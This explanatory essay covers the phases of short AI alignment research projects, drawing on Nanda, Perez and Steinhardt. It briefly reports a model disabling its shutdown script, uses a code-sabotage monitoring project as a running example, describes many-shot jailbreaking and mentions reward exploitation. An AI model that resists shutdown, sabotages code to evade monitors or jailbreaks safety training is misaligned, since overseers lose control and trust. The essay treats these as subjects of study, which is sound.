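# Explore, understand and distill: the phases of a short alignment research project

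## What a short alignment project is, and the stages it passes through

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. A short alignment project takes one or two people between a day and three months. The longest of these projects produce a paper, while the shortest may produce a few plots and show that an idea does not work.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who supervises beginners, has used nearly the whole range of project lengths in one selection process. In the call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda asks each candidate to work for about 12 hours on a problem of their choice and submit a write-up. The best 32 or so join a training phase that ends with a two-week project in pairs, and about eight of them then spend 12 weeks writing a paper. MATS is a nonprofit that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors,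 experienced researchers who suggest problems, criticise results and meet each newcomer for at least an hour a week. It announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for its summer 2026 cohort.

Short projects suit beginners partly because a first choice of problem is usually poor, and a short project loses only a few days to it. Doing one also helps beginners judge whether the work suits them. When a commenter on Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) asked how long to spend comparing research fields before committing to one, Nanda answered that a weekend spent on a small project would probably teach a newcomer more about this than reading a lot of papers would.

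That guide recommends two sizes of project. A mini-project is a throwaway practice exercise that takes one to five days, and a newcomer does several over two to four weeks. A sprint is a more serious attempt that lasts one to two weeks. It ends with a post-mortem (a review of what worked and what did not) and a decision to continue or switch to a different question. Most sprints stop there, but some grow into larger projects. *Steering RL Training*, which compares ways to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its reward, grew out of work from Nanda's training phase.

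A short project can fit into a week only because experiments on language models are fast. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions improve. When the trained model processes an input, it computes more numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of models through these internal numbers. An experiment can be as simple as rewording a question and comparing the answers, or it can involve recording the activations or overwriting some of them to see how the output changes. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while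 researchers can look at billions of signals in an artificial network in a few minutes. He said the hard part is working out which signals mean anything.

### Four stages, and a weekend spent on Othello

Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. A project that took Nanda about 20 hours in 2023 shows what a researcher does in each stage. It predates the scheme, and Nanda cites it only as an example of exploration, but the write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, is detailed enough to follow the project from start to finish.

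Ideation is the choice of a problem or domain. It can take a long search, or no time if a mentor provides a question. Nanda started from a puzzle in a paper by Kenneth Li and colleagues. They had trained a small network to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which one move can turn many of the opponent's pieces to the mover's colour. The network received only lists of moves, never the board, but Li's team could recover the position of the pieces from its activations using probes, which are small classifiers fitted to activations.

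The puzzle was why a linear probe failed on Othello, with an error rate of 20.4%, when a more complicated nonlinear probe got down to 1.7%. A linear probe looks for a single direction in the space of activations. For example, averaging a model's activations as it processes text about cats gives a result that points along a "cat" direction. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* introduces it as "the dumbest possible technique". Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe was obscuring something simple. The answer would matter either way, because much interpretability work assumes that models store concepts as directions. Li had also released the model, data and code, so Nanda could start without building anything.

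During exploration, the researcher has no definite hypothesis yet and aims to gain information. Nanda ran standard tools over the network. One was activation patching, which involves running the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copying activations from one run into the other, and noting which copies change the output. Some neurons (the individual units of the network) responded on every other move, but on odd-numbered moves in some games and even-numbered moves in others. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed.

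Understanding starts once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. The aim is to become convinced that it is true or false. Nanda's hypothesis was that the network records whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. If so, a linear probe restricted to odd moves, or to even ones, should work, because on those moves the two descriptions are equivalent. The probe reached near-perfect accuracy, and it transferred reasonably well to the remaining moves once Nanda flipped its answers. This also explained the earlier failure, because the sign of the signal reverses every turn and a single linear probe cannot account for that across a whole game.

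A probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses, so Nanda also tested whether changing the activations changed the network's predictions. When he reversed the activations along the probe's direction for one square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda calls this the weakest part of the investigation, because it took some tuning and he tried it on a few cases instead of running a systematic benchmark.

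Distillation turns the findings into a few claims, with evidence that would persuade a sceptical outsider. This is harder than convincing oneself. The findings from Nanda's weekend came down to about three claims: the network stores the board linearly, it does so in terms of "mine" and "theirs", and editing the stored board changes the network's moves. Writing this up took Nanda far longer than the research had. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) published the finding later that year in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

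Few weekends go like this. Nanda was already an experienced researcher and still called the experiment "shockingly successful".

### Going back

Nanda describes the four stages as a cycle and expects researchers to move backwards through it often. One of Nanda's sample hypotheses is that a chat model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. Suppose a researcher tests this and finds something stored there, but it resembles a summary for some requests and not for others. The hypothesis was badly posed, and more tests of it will not help. The researcher has to go back to exploring, perhaps for an afternoon, before there is anything worth testing again.

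Distillation can also send researchers back to understanding, or even to exploration, because writing a claim out for a stranger exposes an experiment that nobody ran or shows that the result is messier than it seemed. Nanda says this does not mean anyone has made a mistake. The stages also blur within a single hour, as a researcher makes a guess, runs a quick check and revises the guess.

The labels are still useful because each stage calls for different behaviour. "What changes in a language model when its developers train it to chat?" is a good question to explore, but it doesn't suit the understanding stage because it contains no claim that a single result could show to be true or false. A beginner who cannot tell which stage the project is in will apply the wrong standard.

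### Perez's three phases

Before Nanda, Ethan Perez (2024) divided a project this way in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, which names three "modes of research". In the exploratory phase, a researcher talks to colleagues about which problems matter, skims papers and tries out ideas with experiments that take a day or less. In the execution phase, which fills most of the project, the researcher repeatedly runs an experiment overnight, reads the results in the morning and implements the next one during the day. The writing phase covers a running log for collaborators and the eventual paper. Perez allows two to four weeks or more for the paper, partly because drafting it reveals missing experiments.

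Perez's exploratory phase covers Nanda's ideation and the early part of exploration. Perez's execution phase covers the rest of exploration and all of understanding. Writing corresponds to Nanda's distillation, except that Perez's log begins with the first experiments and continues alongside the other work.

Perez treats the middle of a project as one phase, while Nanda divides it at a boundary that matters a great deal. The two supervise different kinds of work. Perez's list of what makes a strong collaborator gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight. In projects where that matters so much, the researcher often knows early what success would look like, such as a method beating its rivals or a number going up. An interpretability project may have no such number, and much of the work is finding out what to ask. Perez explicitly excludes interpretability from those criteria,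 and offers interpretability researchers the accompanying workflow only as an example of how to set priorities. Perez's three phases are therefore not evidence against Nanda's finer division. Their agreement on fast early experiments and on drafts that expose gaps counts for a little more because it comes from different kinds of project.

### Which skills to practise first

A beginner cannot learn all four stages at once. Nanda's guide proposes an order based on how long it takes a person to find out whether they did something well.

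| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Grasping the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or pivot; spotting a bad idea without doing a project on it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

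The argument is that people learn by acting and seeing what happens, so they learn fastest when results come back soonest. For example, a newcomer who runs ten small experiments a day gets about 200 results in a month of working days. In the same month, someone working in sprints decides two to four times whether to continue, and may not learn whether the original problem was a good one.

Nanda therefore tells beginners to practise exploration and understanding first, and to skip ideation by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor. Starting with their own ideas is particularly risky because, in Nanda's experience, novices tend to become convinced of their ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones.

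The case for postponing distillation is weaker. Writing up results is in the "days" row, level with exploring, so speed of feedback alone is not a reason to leave it until last. Nanda does rate the harder part, writing clearly for other people, as slower to learn, and a throwaway project seldom produces much worth reading. But the 12-hour application task requires a write-up and an executive summary, so a newcomer hoping to enter the field that way has to practise distillation from the start.

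### What the advice rests on

The only evidence for the four stages is Nanda's experience as a supervisor, which is extensive. Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers by April 2025, and MATS says about 60 of its scholars have worked with Nanda. Neither Nanda nor Perez reports a comparison between newcomers who followed such a scheme and newcomers who did not, and Nanda warns that the advice reflects subjective experience and may not carry over to other people. The scholars were also unusual because they had got through a competitive selection and had an expert checking their work every week. Someone working alone might do worse with the same scheme, or might need it more.

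Neither outcome figures nor the scheme's popularity shows that dividing a project into these stages produces better research. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but we would expect a high figure from any programme that picks promising applicants, almost regardless of how it teaches them. MAIA's *Week 8*, the closing session of a course from MIT's student alignment group, lists exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation among the things participants should be able to describe, which shows only that teachers find the division useful.

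Nanda also limits the advice by subject. It is for interpretability and, more generally, empirical science with short feedback loops, "possibly even beyond that". Plenty of alignment work falls outside this scope. MATS has tracks in theory and in policy and governance, and a fellow trying to prove a theorem doesn't get new results every few minutes. Empirical projects can fall outside it too, if each experiment needs a week-long training run.

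## Exploring before there is a hypothesis

During exploration, before there is a definite hypothesis, a researcher builds up what Nanda calls "surface area", the knowledge and intuition around a problem. Someone who has read two hundred of a model's answers, knows which rewordings change them and has seen a few odd plots has many more places to start than someone who has only a title for the project.

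Exploring differs from reading papers, which can show what other people have found but not how a particular model responds to a particular prompt. An explorer may still need to read, and Nanda thinks it is fine to stop for half a day to learn some background. Exploration is harder to tell apart from aimless tinkering, since both involve trying things without a plan, but an explorer keeps asking whether the last hour taught them anything and does something else if it didn't.

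Exploration differs from hypothesis testing in the reason for running an experiment. Researchers testing a hypothesis choose an experiment because some results would count for a claim and others against it, whereas researchers who are exploring choose one because it is quick and might turn up something interesting. They often can't say beforehand what that would be. They do make guesses while exploring, sometimes dozens in a day, but they can easily drop any of them.

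In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, Nanda described three ways of working: trying to confirm a guess, trying to break it, and gaining surface area on a system he found confusing. He said the last had been the most productive for him and that his biggest insights seemed to come from it.

### Why beginners get stuck

Beginners often stall in the early days of a project. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda says this happens because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They think they should have a clear goal and an obvious next step, and they feel bad because they don't. Nanda considers it normal to lack these early in a project. He says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is happening and what their plan is.

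Anyone who can't yet write down a claim and a result that would count against it is still exploring. If they are stuck and recognize this, they can pick any quick way of looking at the model, and it hardly matters whether it is the best one. If they think the project is missing a hypothesis instead, they will sit and try to think of one, or seize the first that comes to mind and start designing a careful test.

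Nobody has counted how often the diagnosis is right. People also get stuck because they don't know the basic techniques or because the problem is bad, and exploring more freely will not fix either.

There is some evidence from outside AI that focusing on a hypothesis can make people miss other patterns in their data. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students a made-up dataset containing the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. They asked one group to consider three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and then to say whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what they concluded. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a gorilla waving. Among 33 students, the odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high in the group without hypotheses (P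 = 0.034). Students could test the hypotheses without plotting the data, and those who were given them very often didn't plot it.

The sample is small, and the result only just passes the usual test of significance. The paper's phrase "almost five times more likely" also overstates the effect, because an odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, raised a more basic objection. They argued that a gorilla means nothing in health data, just as a gorilla-shaped cloud means nothing to a meteorologist, and that scientific discoveries are not usually as easy to recognise as a gorilla. They also denied that anyone can explore without hypotheses, because choosing what to measure, and with which tool, already involves a guess about what matters. They compared this to a fishing expedition,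 where the choice of net affects the catch. Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied that an idea has to emerge before it can become a formal hypothesis, and that researchers can look at rich data with an open mind as well as testing something.

Much of this disagreement is about how loosely to use the word "hypothesis". The experiment supports the fairly narrow advice to plot data even when the question doesn't need a plot. But Felin and colleagues are right that the choice of tool limits what a researcher can find. A researcher who fits a linear probe assumes that the model stores the concept as a direction, and may miss it if the model stores it some other way. That is a good reason to use several tools in the first few days.

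### The toolkit

The easiest tool to use is reading. A language model's output is text, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer (the "chain of thought"), which often gives a good first idea of how they reached the answer. The data going into an experiment is worth reading just as closely. Nanda says it is often quite bad, and that noticing its flaws and building a better dataset is sometimes most of the work of a project.

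Another way to explore is to vary the prompt, the text the model receives. The researcher changes one detail at a time and sees which changes alter the answer. This requires no access to the model's internals, and it is an experiment because the researcher controls what changes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, describes an investigation of a model that was solving maths problems and would soon be shut down. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but the team found a more benign explanation. Nanda says simple methods that didn't use the model's internals were enough, and one was to find a minimal change to the prompt that stopped the behaviour.

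Probing for a concept, as Nanda did with the Othello board, looks inside the model. To probe for danger, for example, a researcher could collect 200 sentences, half of them about something dangerous, run the model on each and record the activations at one layer. They would then fit a linear probe to tell the two halves apart and test it on new sentences. If it works, the model's activations probably carry information about danger. The probe has to be simple, or it may recognise the concept by itself. In The Inside View, Nanda imagined using GPT-3 as the probe to find out whether a much weaker model can recognise adjectives. GPT-3 can already recognise adjectives, so its success wouldn't show whether the weaker model can.

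Steering is one way to follow up a probe. One of Nanda's exercises for newcomers is to average a model's activations over 32 happy prompts, subtract the average over 32 sad ones, and add the difference to the model's activations while it writes. If the text becomes more cheerful, the direction affects what the model does. Another tool, the logit lens, shows what word the model would predict if it stopped computing partway through.

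The researcher should plot every result, preferably in more than one way, because an average can hide where a model does badly. A model that is slightly worse at everything can have the same score as one that fails completely on one kind of question. Nanda suggests making a new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick. The plots can be ugly. He estimates that he spent about four of the 20 hours of his Othello project making attractive graphics, and thinks he could have spent much less.

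When none of this suggests a next step, Nanda recommends setting a timer for five minutes and listing anything that seems worth trying or might explain a puzzling result. The list does not have to be good. In the interview he said that someone with four explanations is in a much stronger position than someone with none, even though the explanations are probably wrong, because it is hard to notice a surprise without some idea of what to expect. He also advises explorers to assume that they probably haven't thought of the true explanation.

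The researcher keeps all of this in a research log, which records in order what they ran, what the results were and how they interpreted them. A separate highlights document holds only the most striking results, which makes connections between them easier to see. The full log is still necessary because nobody can tell in advance which observations will matter. Early in the Othello project, Nanda saw that some parts of the network attended only to every other move, but he recognised only in hindsight that this was the first hint of his eventual result.

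Nothing in the highlights counts as a finding yet. Yanai and Lercher admit that free exploration generates many false patterns. Even in pure noise, about five of every hundred comparisons will pass the usual 5% significance test.

### A first day on chat training

Suppose a newcomer starts by asking what changes in a model during chat training. The person, numbers and results below are invented.

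She has downloaded two versions of a small model. The base model has only learned to continue text, and the chat model is the same network after its developers trained it further on conversations. By ten o'clock she has put 20 requests to both and is reading the answers side by side. The chat model mostly does as she asks. The base model often continues the request as if it came from a web page. When she asks how to make pancakes, it adds four more questions about pancakes. She logs this, along with the chat model's odd refusal to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

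Next she puts a few lines of polite dialogue in front of each request, and now the base model gives a sensible answer to 14 of the 20. This surprises her, because she had assumed that chat training taught models to answer questions. She adds the result to the highlights.

To see where the two models still differ, she plots how far apart their predictions are at each word of the chat model's answers. The gap is large for the first few words of an answer and then falls nearly to zero, which gives her a second highlight.

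After lunch she goes back to the frozen program and tries other requests containing "kill": kill the lights, kill time, kill a weed. When her hourly timer goes off, she checks the log and sees that her last nine entries all record the model overreacting to that word, so she stops.

She has no idea what to do next, so she sets a timer for five minutes and writes down 11 questions. One is whether the base model already distinguishes requests that the chat model will refuse from those it will answer. She collects 100 requests of each kind, records the base model's activations on them and fits a linear probe to predict refusal. The probe is right on 93% of new requests. She is delighted, but when she reads her data she finds that nearly all the refused requests contain a violent or criminal word. She then tries the probe on 30 harmless requests that contain such words and that the chat model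 answers. It labels 26 of them as refusals, so it may only be detecting those words.

By six o'clock she has about 40 log entries and no hypothesis, but she has narrowed her question from "What changes during chat training?" to "Why do the two versions disagree mainly at the start of an answer?", which is specific enough to work on the next day. Nanda says that finding the right question is often most of the work of exploring, and that turning it into a precise hypothesis is often easy after that.

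*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a real project that took a similar route. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a base model with one trained to reason at length, measuring how far their predictions differed at each step of the reasoning model's text. The few large differences were mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. When the base model continued from "Wait", it was decent at backtracking too. This suggested that the base model already had the ability but was bad at telling when to use it. To check, they had the base model write the text while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack, and this recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nanda's team calls its account "stylised", so the real path probably had more dead ends.

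### Information per unit time

Nanda wants researchers to keep asking themselves while exploring, "am I getting enough information per unit time?" By that measure, a five-minute plot that yields a little information is better than an overnight run that yields slightly more. Nanda advises stopping to look for a faster way to learn before starting anything that takes over 30 minutes.

He does not define the measure precisely. Information theory has an exact version, the expected drop in uncertainty over a list of possibilities, but an explorer doesn't have that list. For the same reason, calculating the best order for a set of experiments makes more sense once a project has definite steps.

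A more serious weakness is that a beginner may not notice when a result is informative. The newcomer in the example was surprised that a base model would answer questions once the prompt looked like a conversation. Someone who had worked with base models would have expected that, and might have been surprised by something the newcomer scrolled past. Yanai and Lercher point out that their students only needed to know roughly what a gorilla looks like, whereas researchers at the edge of a scientific field need deep knowledge to see that a pattern is surprising. Nanda accepts this too. He thinks exploration should eventually feel like play, but he tells beginners not to worry about that at first, because it requires well-calibrated intuitions.

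Writing down a prediction before each experiment makes it a little easier for a newcomer to tell whether she learned anything from it. If she was confident of the result and was right, she learned almost nothing, however good the plot looks. A wrong prediction means she learned something, but she needs a mentor or a literature search to find out whether the result would be new to anyone else.

Experienced researchers disagree about how far to trust curiosity. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responded to the new approach of Nanda's team with the story of Galileo, who had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, because Galileo had long been working on the major questions of astronomy. Bau agreed and added more about those questions to the story.

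Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores more freely than Nanda's. In one project that Lindsey supervised, the researchers began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two trying things without a crisp goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's assistant persona. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team attributes such successes partly to excellent judgement and partly to early access to new models, where researchers have a high chance of finding something interesting. Nanda's team doesn't expect many readers to have these advantages.

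As a compromise, the team often recommends that people early in their research choose a tentative task, explore with it in mind for a few days, and then reconsider it. The newcomer's task might be to make the base model's answers indistinguishable from the chat model's using only the prompt. Nanda's team found that searching through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro was much less productive before the team had a goal like this. A task gives beginners a way to judge what matters before they can do so by instinct.

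### Going too deep and staying too shallow

Exploration goes wrong in two opposite ways. Some people find one strange result and spend days on it. Others try many things once without following up on any, so after a week they have 30 plots and little to say about them.

Following an anomaly is often how a project succeeds, so avoiding them would be a mistake. In the Othello project, Nanda found by activation patching that neuron 1393 alone recovered 75% of the effect he was studying. He dropped his other work to find out why, and this led to the main result. But once his probe was working, he was easily drawn into inspecting more and more neurons even after he had stopped learning much from them, and he did better when he made himself move on.

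Nanda's safeguard is a timer that goes off every hour or two, when the researcher stops to look over the log and ask whether they are making progress. Between alarms they can get on with the work, since Nanda thinks people should not try to choose priorities and act on them at the same time.

The check will eventually catch someone who has gone too deep, because they will have to admit that the last hour taught them nothing. But someone who tries a new technique every 20 minutes will learn some small thing every hour and pass each time. They also need to ask a question such as whether they understand anything from yesterday's log better than they did yesterday. If they don't, they should spend the next hour on an item already in the highlights. It is harder to say how many hours of learning nothing justify giving up on a direction.

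An hourly check misses some rabbit holes, because each hour brings a little progress on something that doesn't matter. So Nanda's team also stops at least once every few days to ask what the big idea is and which threads look most promising. The team recommends bringing in someone from outside the project at the end of a period of exploration, since a person who has just spent three days on one neuron will struggle to judge whether it is interesting.

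## Deciding which experiment to run first

During the exploration phase, a researcher has to judge by feel whether an experiment is worth an hour, but once the project has definite steps, they can work out roughly which one to do first. Suppose two newcomers want to know whether one AI model, acting as a monitor, can catch deliberate flaws in code written by another. They need a set of programming tasks, a model that will sabotage some of them, and a monitor that can tell sabotaged code from normal code. If any one of these turns out to be impossible, the other two are of little use.

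Starting with the easiest part of a project can waste work, though most people would do it because they know how and it feels like a warm-up. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt writes in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) that he used to do this by default, and often found an obstacle in the hard part that made the whole plan unworkable. For instance, he might make sure that an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, and then realise that it was too inflexible for realistic uses. The easy work was mostly wasted, because he had to rethink the entire structure.

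Steinhardt's rule is to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time, which favours steps that are quick and likely to fail. This can differ from starting with the hardest part, since people call a task hard either because it is likely to fail or because it takes a long time. He compares a tricky calculation, which will take a few days but resembles many the researcher has done before, with a much shorter task of an unfamiliar kind. The unfamiliar task should come first, because an afternoon may be enough to show that it can't be done, before the researcher has spent days on the calculation.

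### One example, two answers

In Steinhardt's main example, one task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and another takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The project needs both to succeed, so if one fails there is no reason to do the other.

One way to choose is to calculate how much time each order saves on average. If the researcher does the short task first, it has a 10% chance of failing and saving them the 240 minutes the long one would take, for an average of 24 minutes. If they do the long task first, it has a 60% chance of failing and saving them 30 minutes, for an average of 18. So the short task goes first, although the long one is six times as likely to fail.

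This calculation assumes that a failure shows only when the task is over. Steinhardt's second calculation assumes that a failure can show at any moment, and that the risk in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the work has been going on. If failures arrive at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of finishing a task of T hours without one is e^(−λT). This equals the task's chance of success, p, so λ = ln(1/p)/T. The researcher starts with the task that has the highest λ.

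| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 90% | 40% |
| Length (T) | 0.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Average time saved by doing it first | 24 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Failure rate, ln(1/p)/T | 0.21 per hour | 0.23 per hour |

The long task now goes first by a narrow margin, because starting it no longer means committing four hours to it. Under the second assumption, if the task fails, it does so after about an hour and 40 minutes on average.

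The first assumption suits a training run that produces one score at the end. The second is more accurate for work such as writing the programming tasks by hand, where the newcomers might realise within half an hour that they can't think of a subtle flaw. Steinhardt expects both to be somewhat wrong in practice.

In this example the order hardly matters. If failures show only at the end, the project takes 246 minutes on average with the short task first and 252 with the long one first. If they can show at any time, the averages are about 170 and 169. The better order saves between one and six minutes, while seeing failures as they happen saves well over an hour.

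The order matters much more when the tasks are very different. Steinhardt also considers a 12-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a two-hour task with a 65% chance. On average, starting with the long one saves 12 minutes, and starting with the short one saves more than four hours.

### Longer lists of tasks

If the tasks are independent, the first calculation has a shortcut that works for any number of them. The researcher divides the time each task takes by its chance of failure and starts with the smallest result. For Steinhardt's short task that is 30/0.1, or 300, and for the long one it is 240/0.6, or 400. Steinhardt preferred failure rates partly because he thought the first calculation became unmanageable with more than two tasks, since the researcher would have to compare every possible order, and ten tasks have over 3.6 million. Operations researchers have studied the same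 problem for decades, with applications such as testing the parts of a machine that works only if every part does. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews their results, and *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) traces the rule back to 1960.

The rule works because swapping two neighbouring tasks doesn't affect the rest of the list. Suppose the two tasks take times a and b and have chances of success p and q. Doing the first before the second takes a + pb on average, and the reverse order takes b + qa. The first order is faster exactly when a/(1 − p) is smaller than b/(1 − q), so a researcher can sort the whole list by that ratio. The same rule covers Steinhardt's second assumption if a and b are the average times the tasks take before they either fail or finish.

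The assumption that the steps fail independently is the weak point. A model that understands code badly may be bad at both hiding flaws and spotting them, so the newcomers' steps could fail together. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the list grows. Agnetis and colleagues note a similar difficulty when some tests must come before others. Neither difficulty matters much for a short project, since five steps have only 120 possible orders.

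Bad estimates are a bigger problem. Steinhardt admits that his numbers are made up, and he sorts chances of success into rough groups. Even when he has been practising, his estimates of how long a task will take are off by about 30% on average. In the main example, raising the short task's chance of success from 90% to 95% would reverse the first answer, and few newcomers could tell those two probabilities apart. The calculation is useful when one step is clearly quicker or more doubtful than the others, but when the answers are close, it is better to pick a step and start.

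A researcher with plenty of computing power should also mostly count their own hours rather than computing time. Agnetis and colleagues prove that, in their model, the only reason to run tests side by side is to meet a deadline, because if one test fails, the others running alongside it are wasted. But a two-week sprint does have a deadline, and an overnight run takes almost none of the researcher's time.

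The mathematics shows which order is best if the estimates are right, but not whether researchers who think this way get more done. The evidence for that is Steinhardt's own record. He made little progress for over a year, adopted the approach, and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed too. He also expects that sorting tasks by failure rate will make people two to three times as efficient, but he doesn't report testing this on anyone else.

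### Making failures show sooner

Since early warning saves so much time, Steinhardt recommends quickly checking whether each step is feasible before doing any of them in full, which he calls de-risking. For example, a researcher who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples, read several and compute some simple statistics before spending days on the rest.

The two newcomers could write ten programming tasks instead of 500, ask an existing model to hide a flaw in each, and read what it produces. Within a morning, they would know whether the model refuses or writes flaws that anyone could spot. They could show the ten programs to a monitor that afternoon. Building the full dataset had seemed necessary before anything else, but they can start with this small sample.

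A ceiling is an estimate of the best result a system could reach. To get one, the researcher replaces a difficult component with a version that cheats, perhaps by using information unavailable in real use. The newcomers could show their monitor the honest version of each program next to the sabotaged one. If the monitor still misses most of the flaws, a cleverer prompt is unlikely to help, and they can skip writing one. If it does well, they know only that the task isn't hopeless.

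Cheating on the wrong component leaves the risk untested. If the main doubt is whether a model can write subtle flaws at all, writing the flaws by hand lets the newcomers test the monitor but doesn't show whether the model can write them. In such cases Steinhardt suggests cheating on everything except the doubtful part.

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, teaches students to do much the same. In *Velocity in Research*, he uses "the core" to mean whatever is needed to answer this week's question, and tells students to fake or simplify the rest. One of his examples is an algorithm meant to discover by trial and error how a team should be organised, such as whether it should have a hierarchy. Nobody knew whether the algorithm would settle on an answer quickly enough to be useful. The researchers tested it on simulated teams instead of building software for real ones, using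 rough guesses about how much each arrangement would help. It settled quickly enough to justify continuing.

A baseline is a simple existing method that the new one has to beat. Steinhardt warns that complicated methods often do worse than simple ones. The newcomer who trained a probe to predict refusals could have first tried predicting them from a list of violent and criminal words. The list would probably have scored nearly as well as the probe, and she would have known at once that 93% was not an impressive score.

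Results are easier to interpret with both a baseline and a ceiling. Suppose the newcomers' monitor catches 70% of the sabotaged programs. If the baseline, a one-line prompt, catches 20% with the same number of false alarms, and the ceiling, the cheating monitor, catches 95%, the newcomers have made a large improvement and could still make another. If the prompt catches 66% and the cheating monitor 72%, they have improved very little on the baseline and have almost no room to improve further.

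### From a chat window to reinforcement learning

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez cites Steinhardt's essay and turns the idea into an ordered table of methods for getting a language model to do something. Researchers start at the top and skip a method only if they have a very strong reason.

| Method | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Chatting | Sends 10 to 100 messages to several models and rewrites the prompt to fix the mistakes |
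| Prompting with examples | Adds one to ten hand-picked examples of good answers, then as many as the prompt will hold |
| Best-of-N sampling | Collects N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one that a classifier or another model scores highest |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples of good answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains the model by rewarding answers that score well |

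Perez calls reinforcement learning a last resort because it takes longer, uses more computing power and requires more complicated code.

This looks like the "easiest first" habit that Steinhardt had to break, but Steinhardt's project needs every task to succeed, whereas any one of Perez's methods might be enough. Ünlüyurt gives the matching rule for alternatives, which is to divide the time each method takes by its chance of *success* and start with the smallest result. If an hour of chatting has a 30% chance of working and 60 hours of reinforcement learning have an 80% chance, the results are about 3 and 75, so chatting should come first.

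Methods that take little time and compute are useful even when they fail, because they show what the more demanding ones will need. Someone who has read 100 bad answers has a better idea of what to put in the fine-tuning data. Best-of-N sampling is a particularly good check before reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards whatever scores highly. If the highest-scoring answers out of 100 are long and flattering, the researcher learns before training anything that the reward is faulty.

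In a January 2025 post about their tools, Hughes and Perez say that Perez does about 75% of his work in "de-risk mode", trying ideas in quick, disposable code. Their example is many-shot jailbreaking, which gets around a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Trying it out took about 50 lines of code. Nanda commented that in interpretability, where an experiment may take minutes or seconds, researchers often spend almost an entire project in this mode.

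Perez wrote the ladder in early 2024. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so researchers can now answer more questions by chatting with one. Hand-picked examples matter less, though they still help with an unusual format or a base model. Best-of-N sampling is also less necessary for improving answers, but it is as useful as ever for checking a reward.

Researchers can usually get a strong model to do an ordinary task without training it, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are still essential when training is the subject of the research. For example, the project on reward exploitation that grew out of Nanda's training phase was about what a model learns from a flawed reward, which researchers can't find out by chatting with a finished model.

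Training experiments also take less of a researcher's time than they used to. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, a 2026 account of one researcher's habits, describes giving an idea to an AI agent, which runs the whole experiment on a rented processor while the researcher does something else. Complicated code is therefore a weaker reason to put off training than it was in 2024. The run still takes time, and so does checking it. The same account describes reviewing the AI's work as the biggest drain on its author's time.

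Whatever the method, a smaller test gives a faster answer. Perez suggests trying a smaller model, or cutting a test set to 1,000 examples or even 300. With 300 examples, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a monitor that catches half the flaws from one that catches 80%, but not to detect a three-point improvement from a new prompt.

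### Careful ordering or many quick attempts

A commenter on Perez's post doubted that Steinhardt's approach suits experiments on neural networks. The approach relies on informative failures, but in deep learning a failed experiment rarely refutes the idea behind it. For example, a monitor may miss a flaw because the prompt is bad, the model is too weak, or there is a bug. The commenter argued that failing to get one idea to work teaches researchers little that they can use elsewhere, and that they should try many distinct approaches quickly to find the one deep insight they need that does carry over.

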